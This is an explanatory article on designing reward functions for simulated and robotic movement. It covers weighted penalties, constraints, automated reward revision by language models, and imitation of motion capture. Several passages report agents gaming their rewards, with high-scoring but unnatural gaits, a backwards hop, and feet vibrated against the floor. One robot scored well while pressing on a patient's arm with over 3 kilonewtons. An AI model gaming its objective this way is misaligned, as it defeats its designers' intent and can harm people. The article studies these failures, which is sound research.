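The shape of the distance penalty can also affect the style of movement. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. They tested three penalties on the finger's distance from the button: the distance itself, its square, and an exponential curve that levels off far from the button. With no effort penalty, the arm learned to press the buttons under all three. Under the squared and exponential penalties, but not the plain distance, it pressed the red button with the base of its index finger, often needing several attempts.

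Among the successful policies, those trained on squared distance were also considerably slower, possibly because squaring removes most of the incentive to move the last few centimetres. At one centimetre from the button, the plain distance is 0.01 metres and its square is 0.0001.

Designers also choose thresholds and reference values. The foot-force penalty in *RuN* starts above a set force, and the posture penalty needs a default posture and a list of the joints it applies to. The weights and curve widths alone account for 20 numbers in the full reward. The simulator's timestep also changes the effect of a given smoothness weight.

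Terms can also be multiplied, as in the backflip reward. The designer can then give each term an exponent in place of a weight:

$$r = \prod_n r_n^{\,w_n}$$

When the reward is a product of factors with exponents of 1, a 10% drop in any factor lowers the whole reward by 10%. The exponents still set the trade-offs between factors, but in terms of percentage changes.

Training often follows a schedule. Ishihara and colleagues taught a robot to stand up by starting it close to upright and gradually moving the starting pose further away. Kim and colleagues introduced harder terrain whenever the robot's score on the current terrain passed a threshold. These choices don't change the reward function, but they influence which of several possible movements the robot learns.

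### A gait that no weight selects

Suppose a robot can walk in three ways. Gait A follows the commanded speed closely but uses a lot of power, gait B follows it less closely but uses very little power, and gait C is in between on both. The reward is the tracking score minus a weight w times power.

| Gait | Tracking | Power | Reward at w = 0.0005 | Reward at w = 0.00125 | Reward at w = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
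| A | 0.95 | 200 W | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.80 | 80 W | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.640 |
| C | 0.85 | 150 W | 0.775 | 0.6625 | 0.550 |

A and B tie when 0.95 − 200w = 0.80 − 80w, which gives w = 0.00125 per watt. A is best below that value, and B is best above it. C is never best, because it beats A only when w is above 0.002 and beats B only when w is below about 0.0007.

C uses less power than A and tracks better than B, so neither beats it on both measures. A designer might well think C looks best of the three, yet never find it by adjusting w.

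A graph with power on the horizontal axis and tracking on the vertical axis shows why. The straight line from B to A passes through a tracking score of 0.8875 at 150 watts, and C lies below it, at 0.85. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight ruler across the graph until it touches the last available point, with the weight setting the ruler's tilt. The ruler can stop at the outer corners, but it can't reach a point such as C that lies in a dent between them.

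The designer has to change the formula to make C score highest. A penalty of 0.003 for each watt above 150 gives A and B 0.80 each and C 0.85. Without the threshold, no per-watt penalty could put C first.

The example also shows why tuning can feel erratic. Raising w from 0.0005 to 0.0012 doesn't change how the robot walks, but raising it further to 0.0013 produces a different gait. A real robot has many more gaits, including blends, and many of its changes will be more gradual. But a small change in a weight can still switch the robot between two quite different ways of moving if they earn nearly the same reward.

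If the robot spends half its time in A and half in B, it averages a tracking score of 0.875 at 140 watts, a higher score and less power than C. A designer who cares only about the totals therefore doesn't need C. But to someone watching, a robot that keeps switching between two gaits is no substitute for one that walks steadily.

### Walking, hopping and pressing buttons

*Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues, 2019) reports that changing only the weight on the effort penalty changed a simulated human's gait. The reward function rewarded the figure for keeping its balance and moving forward at a target speed, penalized effort, and had no term for gait. The figure walked with a higher effort weight and hopped with a lower one. When the weight was too high, it did not learn to walk.

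They also varied the body. In a simple version, each leg joint could produce torque up to a fixed limit. In their proposed version, the limit depended on the joints' position and speed, as it does in people, and a network learned these limits from a detailed muscle simulator. Both versions switched between walking and hopping as the weight changed, but with fixed limits the ankles moved unnaturally fast in either gait. A third version, driven by simulated muscles, walked at every weight in the range, so the weight's effect on gait depended on the body. The researchers judged for themselves how natural each gait looked and invited readers to check their judgement against video.

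Selder and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from 517 trained policies. Most of these controlled the simulated arm in three tasks: pressing buttons, pointing at a target and following a moving one. Their reward had three weights:

$$r = w_{\text{bonus}} f_{\text{bonus}} - w_{\text{distance}} f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}} f_{\text{effort}}$$

In the button task, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate when there was no effort penalty. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference. The researchers concluded that designers don't need a very specific set of weights, because a fairly wide range of combinations works.

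With a bonus weight of 0.25 or less, the finger usually approached the button but did not press it. Larger weights slowed learning, which took 12 million training steps at a weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100. Whether a weight worked well also depended on the task. A weight of 8 worked well for pressing buttons, where the arm collected the bonus once per press, but badly for following a target, where it could collect the bonus at every step.

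The effort term needed the most careful weighting of the three. Weights of 2 or more tended to lower the success rate, depending on how the penalty measured effort. With weights above 10, the arm either failed the task or could press only the nearest button under three of the four effort measures. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 60 policies by the same group, described the effort weight as critical for task performance. One of its effort measures combined muscle commands with joint acceleration, and when the weight on acceleration was raised, the arm successfully pressed only one of the four buttons.

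The two findings are compatible, partly because the relative weight of the bonus and the distance penalty seldom matters. The arm has to approach the button to press it, so both terms favour the same movement. An effort penalty conflicts with both, because an arm uses the least effort when it hangs still. Jiang and colleagues varied an effort weight, which was also the weight most likely to cause trouble in the arm studies.

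The tasks also differ in the alternatives they offer. Legs can move a body forward by walking or hopping, but an arm reaching for a button has fewer options that differ so sharply. With the three gaits, most weights are far from any value at which the gait changes, so a study that samples widely will find long ranges of weights that produce the same gait.

"Workable" was also a lower standard than "natural". Selder and colleagues measured success and completion time and watched videos for obvious faults, but they did not have people rate the movements. They counted a press with the base of the finger as a success. They say better measures of plausible movement are still needed, since judging videos by eye is subjective. Their results are good evidence that an arm will press the button under many weights, but weaker evidence that it will look equally natural doing so.

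### Limits in physical units

Some engineers try to avoid exchange rates by setting limits. Instead of deciding how much reward a sliding foot should cost, the designer requires the foot to slide at no more than 0.1 metres per second on average. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet every limit:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

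Here J is the expected reward, as before, J_{C_k} is the expected total of some cost k, and d_k is its limit.

Kim and colleagues use two kinds of limit. An *average constraint* restricts the mean of a physical quantity, such as foot speed during contact. A *probabilistic constraint* restricts how often something happens, for example by allowing the body to touch the ground in at most 2.5% of steps. In their small example, a four-legged robot is rewarded for moving forward faster than 1 metre per second and for using little torque. Trained on these two rewards alone, it bumps its body and shins, slides its feet at 1.1 metres per second, and doesn't trot as the engineer wants.

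In their account, the engineer needs nine rounds to fix these faults with extra reward terms. Body contact stops only after the engineer has tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 on it. A weight of 10,000 on sliding nearly eliminates it but reduces the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer returns to 1,000. A weight of 10,000 on gait timing finally produces a trot, with slightly more sliding than before.

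With constraints, the engineer adds three limits, one per round: 0.025 for body contact, 0.1 metres per second for sliding and 0.025 for mistimed feet. Each works on the first attempt. The final robot has a speed reward of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the nine-round version, and its feet slide at 0.09 metres per second instead of 0.12.

The comparison of nine rounds with three is more an illustration than a measurement, because the engineer in the story starts each weight far too low. Someone who began at 1,000 would have needed fewer rounds. The main advantage it illustrates is that an engineer can guess that sliding at 0.1 metres per second is acceptable, but could not guess a weight of 1,000 from anything about the foot.

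Kim and colleagues enforce the limits by adding a *barrier* to the objective for each constraint:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithmic barrier acts as a weight that changes automatically with the margin, which is the distance left between the cost and its limit. It lowers the objective at a rate of 1/(t × margin) per unit of cost, so the weight is small while the robot is well within the limit and doubles each time the margin halves. Early in training, when the robot breaks most of the limits, the method temporarily loosens them and then tightens them as the policy improves.

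The full system has three rewards and 11 constraints. Kim and colleagues used it to train six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, and changed only one reward weight between them. When they repeated the move from Raibo to Anymal C, the heavier Anymal C followed commands about as well as Raibo and kept its joints closer to their normal positions than it had under the 12-term reward. A limit on joint angle means much the same thing on both robots, whereas the effect of a posture penalty depends on the size of the other terms in the sum.

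A good deal remains for the engineer to choose:

- The one weight that changed was on torque, and even after a correction for mass it was 30 times larger for the smallest robots than for the humanoid.
- The minimum height for lifting the feet was 5 centimetres for small robots, 7 for larger ones and 15 for the humanoid.
- For the humanoid, Atlas, the team set the permitted hip angles by hand after watching online videos of the robot, so that it would not spread its legs too far.
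- They based the limits on sliding and unwanted body motion on logs from earlier training.
- They specified the timing of the footfalls in advance, so the robots trotted because an engineer had chosen a trot.
- The barrier has its own setting, t. At 10 the robots stayed well within the limits but earned less for following commands, and at 1,000 they broke some of the limits. The team used 100 for every robot.

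A person can picture all of these choices except the torque weight and the barrier setting. This is a real improvement over choosing weights. But a limit can only rule out unacceptable movement, such as a foot that slides too much or lifts too little. It does little to determine which of two acceptable walks is more elegant. Within the limits, that depends largely on the three rewards for accuracy, low torque and smooth commands, which still have weights.

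The kind of limit also matters. In the three-gait example, an average limit of 160 watts does not guarantee gait C. A robot that spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B averages exactly 160 watts, with a tracking score of 0.90. A probabilistic limit that allows more than 160 watts in only 2.5% of steps comes much closer to what the designer wants, because the robot can then use A only briefly.

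### Weights that adjust themselves

Ishihara and colleagues, who work at Sony, went further and removed the reward altogether. Their method describes a task only through constraints, each written as a function g whose total should be zero or more. Each constraint has a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the policy maximises

$$\lambda_1 G_1(\pi) + \lambda_2 G_2(\pi) + \dots + \lambda_M G_M(\pi)$$

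where each G is the expected discounted total of one constraint's g under policy π. This is the usual weighted sum with λ in place of w, but the training process sets the weights. Every so often it raises λ for a constraint that the policy is breaking and lowers it, to no less than zero, for one that the policy meets with room to spare. A designer who switches from radians to degrees should end up with a smaller multiplier and much the same behaviour, so the problem of units largely disappears.

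The test robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs on wheels and had to stand up from random starting poses under five kinds of constraint. At the end, every joint had to be within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target, and the body had to be almost level. Along the way, the robot was not allowed to fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second. With the trained policy, the robot stood up both in simulation and in reality. Policies trained on five hand-written rewards did not reach the target pose.

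Those five rewards are not a strong test of manual weight tuning. Each combines a pose term with a penalty of 1 for falling, and they differ mainly in the curve applied to the pose and in whether the robot earns the reward at every step or only at the end. None has separate terms for floor contact, leg speed or keeping the body level. Ishihara and colleagues say that designing a reward function for the task is not straightforward, but they do not claim that none could work.

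Multipliers also share a weakness of weighted sums. Suppose a designer keeps the tracking reward from the three-gait example and uses a multiplier to limit average power to 160 watts. When the multiplier is below 0.00125, the best gait is A, which uses too much power, so the multiplier rises. Above 0.00125, the best gait is B, which uses much less than the limit, so the multiplier falls. The multiplier settles around this value, and C is never the best gait. A neural network policy may change too gradually to switch cleanly between A and B, but the method does not steer it towards C.

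Writing the constraints is the harder problem for elegant movement. The requirements for standing up are easy to list because most concern safety or the final pose. Ishihara and colleagues left the robot's intermediate poses free, reasoning that they should be arbitrary as long as the robot ends up in the right position. Someone who wanted it to stand up gracefully would care most about those poses and would need to find measurable limits for them.

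## Revising the reward by trial and error

A first reward function, whether it uses weights or limits, seldom produces the movement its designer wanted. The designer trains a policy, watches it, notices a fault such as a dragging foot, changes a term or a number, and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a humorous name for this loop, "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

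Designers have to watch the resulting movement because it can earn a high reward and still look odd. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated bodies on obstacle courses with a reward mainly for moving forward. The bodies learned to run, jump and crouch, but the humanoid flailed its arms as it ran. A designer who wanted a natural run would have had to revise the reward and train again at least once.

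### Thirty experts and a grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people from four American research universities, most of them doctoral students, do the same. Each had an hour to train a creature in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, where a thirsty creature cannot eat. The goal was to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function again consisted of four numbers, and participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

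Booth and colleagues computed the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and compared it with the best behaviour under a plain count of fed steps. The rewards written by 53% of participants failed this test for at least one placement of food and water, so even a perfect learner could do something the participants did not want.

The main cause was that participants rated each situation on its own. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The creature gets 0.3 per step for the nine steps to the food, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 per step for the nine steps back. That adds up to 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step, and the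 best policy under this reward was to keep drinking forever. A designer who rewards good posture at every step can make the same mistake and end up with a robot that stands with good posture but never walks.

Participants also tended to tune their rewards to one particular learner, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. Each participant tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and the researchers later tested all of these with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants in this analysis, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one algorithm. One participant's abandoned reward kept the creature fed for 138,092 steps over the whole of training, while the reward they submitted kept it fed for 1,031 with the same algorithm.

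The researchers also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well creatures learned under them, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

If the same holds for movement, a set of weights reflects the algorithm as well as the designer's taste. A designer may have settled on a particular weight for a penalty on sliding feet because one algorithm happened to produce a good gait with it, and a newer algorithm might need a different weight for the same gait. However, the evidence comes from one small grid, with a goal that a computer could measure by counting. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not readily apply where the true goal is hard to specify. If the goal had been an elegant walk, they could not have worked out how many of the 30 rewards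 were wrong.

### Eureka's 400 reward functions

Language models can take over the proposing and revising. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. A run has five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, so that it knows which quantities a reward can use.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
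3. The system trains a policy under each candidate and gives each policy a task score, such as its success rate.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate again, along with the task score and the value of every reward term at several points during training.
5. It writes 16 new candidates based on that one, and the cycle continues for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, which makes 400 reward functions. They supplied each term's value because a task score alone doesn't show which term is at fault. If a term's value hardly changes during training, for instance, the learner is probably getting little guidance from it.

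In one published example, for a robot hand turning an object, GPT-4 changed a number in the rotation term from 20 to 30, gave the distance term a different curve, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The new penalty mistakenly shrinks as the speed rises. It starts at 0.2 points at a rotation speed of 0.5 and falls to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it barely discourages spinning far too fast. Such mistakes can survive because the system selects rewards by the policy's score, whether or not the code makes sense.

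GPT-4's rewards scored higher than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, using each benchmark's own measure of task performance. Ma and colleagues also showed that people could steer the revisions with written comments, but the automatic loop had no way to rank a graceful solution above a clumsy one with the same score.

### Choosing the best jump

In-context preference learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the task score with a person's judgment. In each round, a language model writes six reward functions, the system trains a policy under each, and a person picks the best and worst from videos of the six resulting policies. The model then receives the reward code behind both videos, the values of their reward terms during training, and a summary of how the winning rewards have changed from round to round. Because the person's choices go into the language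 model's prompt, the system doesn't need to train a separate reward model on them.

Yu and colleagues tried this on a task with no obvious formula, "making a humanoid jump like a real human". The most common solution was a trick in which the humanoid lifted one leg, pushed off with the other, and lowered the first leg late to stay in the air longer. In the first round, the volunteer who judged the videos passed over this jump and chose a humanoid that never left the floor but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off.

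All six versions of the reward function add up the same four terms, which reward upward movement of the torso, little horizontal movement, little force on the feet, and leg joints near their neutral angles. Between versions, the model mainly adjusted each term's *temperature*. The lower the temperature, the more sharply the term responds.

| Round | Upward movement | Horizontal movement | Foot force | Leg joints |
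|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The temperatures partly act as weights. If the torso rises 5 centimetres in one step, the upward term is worth 1.6 points in the first round and 5.3 in the last, while no other term can exceed 1 point.

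No term rewards bending the legs, although the bend is much of what made the jump look human. The leg term is highest when the legs stay near neutral. The crouch probably came from the growing reward for rising, since a hard push needs bent legs, and from the volunteer's habit of choosing humanoids that used both legs. Some of the naturalness therefore came from the volunteer's choices rather than the reward function, so another policy trained on the final code might jump differently.

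Twenty other volunteers compared the result with the best jump the language model had produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the ICPL jump. The jump made without feedback was chosen from 180 candidates, so a larger search does not explain the preference for ICPL's. But the volunteers appear to have compared only one pair of videos, so while their votes are good evidence that this jump looked better, they are weak evidence of how often the method would find one like it.

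A language model can also give reward terms misleading names. For a running task in the same study, the model wrote an "unnatural pose penalty" that very slightly penalises joints at their neutral angles and is practically zero when they are far from them. Over several rounds, the model adjusted the term's temperature, with comments about making it more effective, but never corrected the formula.

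### Written criticism from a VLM

Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, used a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video together with text, to review videos of the movement. Their method, MoVLR, mainly controls a simulated human body with 700 muscles. A planning program works out a movement under the current reward in five or six minutes, without training a policy. The VLM compares a video of this movement with the best one so far and writes a critique that states whether the body did the task, lists the faults, and suggests new reward terms and weights. A second model then makes a few changes to the reward code. The reward remains a readable formula, whereas other systems use a VLM's score directly as the reward.

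In a walking task on rough ground, the early rounds put most weight on height, speed and balance. Later rounds shifted it to foot placement, hip alignment, knee control and step symmetry. Soedarmadji and colleagues liken this to how people learn to move, from rough stability to fine coordination. The prompt offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the order, because it told the VLM not to worry about fine details until the body could do the task.

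These later terms seem to describe parts of a natural walk, and the researchers prompted the VLM to help improve naturalness. However, they measured walking by the distance covered in ten seconds, which doesn't measure how natural the walk was. The body went further with MoVLR's rewards than with those from two other automated methods, including a version of Eureka, on flat, sloping and rough ground. On rough ground it covered 2.76 metres, while a person walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover 12.

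### Which revisions help

By 2026 researchers had published enough of these methods to need a fair comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that treats each method as a configuration of the same loop. It includes 14 methods and compares six of them on 21 tasks. Ten tasks use a robot arm, five are standard tasks with simple simulated bodies, four involve helping a patient, and two ask a humanoid to walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth trained only four.

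REvolve did best in three of the four task groups, and none of the other methods consistently beat the rest. It develops several populations of rewards side by side instead of refining only the single best one. The original REvolve ranked rewards by people's choices between videos, but the BIRD team used benchmark measures to automate the process.

The team then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

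- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- judging candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Tips on writing rewards showed no clear benefit, and neither did feedback on each reward term, which is central to Eureka. The team built two new methods by adding simple design choices to an existing one, and they ranked first and second overall. The experiment judged each choice by its effect on the benchmark score and did not test which choices make movement look better.

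Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains. The team attributes this to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly tunes their coefficients, much as it did with the jump. In a separate test of Eureka with 16 candidates per search, results on seven of the ten arm tasks were about the same whether the model generated the candidates in one large round or in many small ones. A single round did worst on the other three, so feedback was useful where the first attempts had not already solved the task.

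The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward function. Across 40 combinations of four methods and ten arm tasks, the distance between the two fell significantly from the first round to the last in one combination and rose in ten. Being close to the benchmark's reward did not predict a high score either. Revision made the rewards better for training without making them more accurate descriptions of the goal, which fits Singh and colleagues' distinction between reward and fitness. An engineer who reads the final code may therefore learn little about what the robot was supposed to do.

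### High scores for strange movement

Two members of the BIRD team rated 257 clips of the trained policies for completion and naturalness on five-point scales, without knowing which method had produced each clip. Sixty-seven of the clips came from policies for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. Nine of those 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. They gave 73 naturalness ratings in HumanoidBench, and 70 were the lowest possible.

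The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for being upright, moving at close to 1 metre per second and using little effort. It doesn't score which way the robot faces or whether its legs alternate. The strange gaits might still have come from the reinforcement learner, so the team hand-wrote the backwards hop and a second policy that rocks in place. Both earn about as much reward as the learned policies. This proves that the reward does not require walking or crawling, though a natural walk might earn as much or more.

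A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch had a more serious fault. It scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly, however, on a separate measure of human preferences that comes with the same benchmark. Someone watching the video might have missed the problem, because force is hard to see. On the patient-care tasks, the raters' completion scores correlated with the benchmark's scores at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 on the arm tasks.

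The evidence that the raters agreed less about naturalness comes from the few clips that both of them saw.

| Comparison | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two raters | 0.83 (24 clips) | 0.54 (17 clips) |
| Correlation when the same rater saw a clip again | 0.91 (19 repeats) | 0.71 (16 repeats) |
| Exact matches between the two raters | 42% | 53% |

With so few clips, the rough 95% interval for agreement between raters is 0.6 to 0.9 for completion and 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness. These intervals overlap, so the study does not firmly establish that people agree less about naturalness. The raters gave identical scores slightly more often for naturalness than for completion. However, each rater's own scores were less consistent for naturalness, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from shifts in each person's judgement rather than differences in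 taste.

Both raters knew the purpose of the study, and people outside the project might rate the clips differently. This matters for the correlations but hardly for the backwards hop, since one example is enough to show that a reward permits it. The low naturalness ratings for the humanoids also partly reflect failure at the task, as those clips averaged only 0.10 for completion on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 75 clips from all tasks that the raters scored high on completion, 11 scored low on naturalness, so successful but unnatural movement was a real problem in this sample, though not the usual result.

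### Why more search can widen the gap

An automated search keeps whichever candidate reward scores highest, so a larger search is more likely to select a rare trick, even if its candidates are no worse. Suppose that 98% of candidates lead to ordinary walks scoring up to 80 points, and 2% lead to a backwards hop that scores 95. A designer who tries one candidate has a 2% chance of getting the hop. The chance that at least one candidate produces it is 55% in a search of 40 and over 99.9% in a search of 400. Whenever the hop appears, the search keeps it and starts the next round of revisions from it.

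The trick only has to score slightly higher. If a relaxed arm swing lowers the score even a little through the effort term, a thorough search will tend to remove it. If the swing has no effect on the score, it may remain by chance.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as automated methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This is a hypothesis, as the team did not compare naturalness under weaker and stronger searches. Older evidence concerns the agent that learns from the reward rather than the designer of the reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, their behaviour changed abruptly past a certain level of capability.

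The gap may not widen everywhere. On BIRD's arm tasks, naturalness ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.71, so a better search for success could well produce more natural movement too. The gap is more likely to widen for a humanoid, because there are more ways to walk than to do most arm tasks.

Having a person judge the results changes which movements the search selects. The volunteer in Yu and colleagues' study could reject the one-legged jump in the first round, whereas a search for any jump that left the ground would probably have kept it. But volunteers waited several hours for each new set of six videos, so searching through hundreds of candidates this way is impractical.

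## Learning style from recorded movement

A designer who can't describe a natural walk can supply examples of one and reward a robot's policy for movement that resembles them. A computer can make this comparison at every step of training, which is more than a person could watch and judge. The examples usually come from motion capture, but an artist can also draw them.

### Tracking a clip

The most direct approach rewards a body for matching one clip at every moment. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, did this with clips of about half a second to five seconds, including walks, dances, kicks and flips. When the character also had a task, the total reward was 0.7 times an imitation reward plus 0.3 times a task reward. The imitation reward has four parts:

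$$r^I = 0.65\,r_{\text{angles}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocities}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}$$

Each part equals 1 for a perfect match and falls along an exponential curve as the error grows. For the hands and feet, the curve is

$$r_{\text{hands and feet}} = \exp\Big(-40 \sum_e \lVert \hat p_e - p_e \rVert^2\Big)$$

where p̂ is the position of a hand or foot in the clip, in metres, and p is its position on the character. If one hand is 10 centimetres out, this part drops to 0.67. If both hands and both feet are 10 centimetres out, it drops to 0.20. The number 40 sets the tolerance. Joint angles, joint velocities and the centre of mass have their own tolerances, set by the numbers 2, 0.1 and 10.

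The instruction "move like this clip" doesn't determine any of these numbers. The designer has to decide how far off a hand may be, and how to weigh that error against a wrong knee angle. The researchers acknowledge that they defined similarity by hand and that the weights need some care. However, they used the same imitation reward for every clip, from walking to a backflip, whereas a hand-written reward for walking may have to change even for a hop.

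The clip also sets the timing. A number called the *phase* rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, and it determines which frame the character should match. If the character stumbles and takes extra time to recover, it falls behind the clip.

Even a tracking reward can give a high score to the wrong movement. The researchers normally started each training episode at a random point in the clip, so the character experienced the middle of a backflip before it could do the jump that begins one. When they always started from the same position, it learned a small backwards hop instead. The hop scored 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for the real flip.

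In a throwing task, the clip showed a baseball pitch and the goal was to hit a target with the ball. With only the task reward, the character ran to the target carrying the ball and hit it in 93% of trials. With only the imitation reward, it pitched but hit the target in 5%. With both, it pitched and hit the target in 75%, so getting a recognizable throw meant losing some accuracy.

Later methods learn how to combine the tracking errors. *DeepMimic*'s hand-made reward is hard to generalise across many movements, according to *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) applies an alternative to a simulated body with muscles. At each step, a network receives the full list of errors. It learns to tell this list from a list of zeros, and its output becomes the reward. As the body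 improves, the network penalises the remaining errors more heavily. The designer no longer sets the weights but still chooses which errors to list and which clip to follow.

### A discriminator as the reward

Often the designer doesn't want a copy of any clip. A game character has to turn and punch wherever the player sends it, in the manner of the recordings but not in their order. In *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, Peng and colleagues therefore dropped frame-by-frame matching and rewarded resemblance to a whole collection of clips. The judge is a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell recorded movement from the policy's own. Training repeats four steps:

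1. The policy controls the character, and the computer stores every pair of successive states, a thirtieth of a second apart.
2. The discriminator gives each pair a score D, which a formula converts into a style reward. The computer adds this to the task reward with equal weights of 0.5.
3. The discriminator trains on pairs from the recordings, for which it should output +1, and pairs from the policy, for which it should output −1.
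4. The policy trains on the combined reward. As its movement gets closer to the recordings, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

The formula for the style reward is

$$r^S = \max\big(0,\ 1 - 0.25(D-1)^2\big)$$

A pair with D = 1 earns 1, a pair with D = 0 earns 0.75, and a pair with D = −1 earns 0. The formula looks arbitrary, but its effect follows from the way the discriminator trains. Suppose one kind of pair makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the policy's movement. Its contribution to the training error is

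$$p(D-1)^2 + q(D+1)^2$$

which is smallest when D = (p − q)/(p + q). If the policy reproduces the collection perfectly, p equals q for every pair, so D is 0 and the reward is 0.75. Only recorded movement that the policy almost never produces earns close to 1. The reward therefore depends on how common a movement is in the recordings compared with how common it is in the policy's behaviour.

In practice, the discriminator only approximates this ideal. Its training includes a penalty that discourages sharp changes in D near recorded movement. Without this penalty, training fluctuated widely and the resulting movements had visible faults.

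The designer also chooses what the discriminator receives. Peng and colleagues gave it the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the velocities, a character meant to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. The time span matters too, because two states a thirtieth of a second apart contain very little of a movement's phrasing. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross rough terrain, gives its discriminator short sequences of states instead.

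The largest collection in *AMP* had 56 clips of eight people, about seven minutes in all. A character trained on it walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, with no rule for when to switch. A character trained only on walking clips kept walking when the task required running, and scored 0.46 on the task instead of 0.90. Another character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed both actions.

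Tracking still copies a particular movement more accurately. In a backflip, the joints were on average 15 centimetres from their recorded positions under *AMP* and 7.6 centimetres under *DeepMimic*. For a front flip, the *AMP* character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. *MimicKit*'s more recent comparison also found that *AMP* tracks a clip poorly but can reproduce its general behaviour.

### Four and a half seconds of a German Shepherd

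In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether AMP could replace a hand-written reward on a real robot. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. They trained a four-legged robot, the A1, to follow speed commands, with a reward weighted 0.65 on style and 0.35 on the task.

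They compared this policy with two others. One was trained with a published reward that had 13 hand-written style terms, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration and changes in action. The other was trained with only the task reward. The table shows each policy's cost of transport in simulation, where lower numbers mean less energy use.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Dog recordings | 13 hand-written terms | Task reward only |
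|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The task-only policy followed the commands very accurately by vibrating the robot's feet against the floor, which was too violent to try on the real robot. The other two were about equally accurate, though at most of the commanded speeds the policy trained on dog recordings ran slightly slow and the one trained with the hand-written reward ran slightly fast. On the real A1, the dog-trained policy changed from a pace, in which the legs on one side move together, to a canter when the command jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second. The robot also followed commands for speeds not in the recordings.

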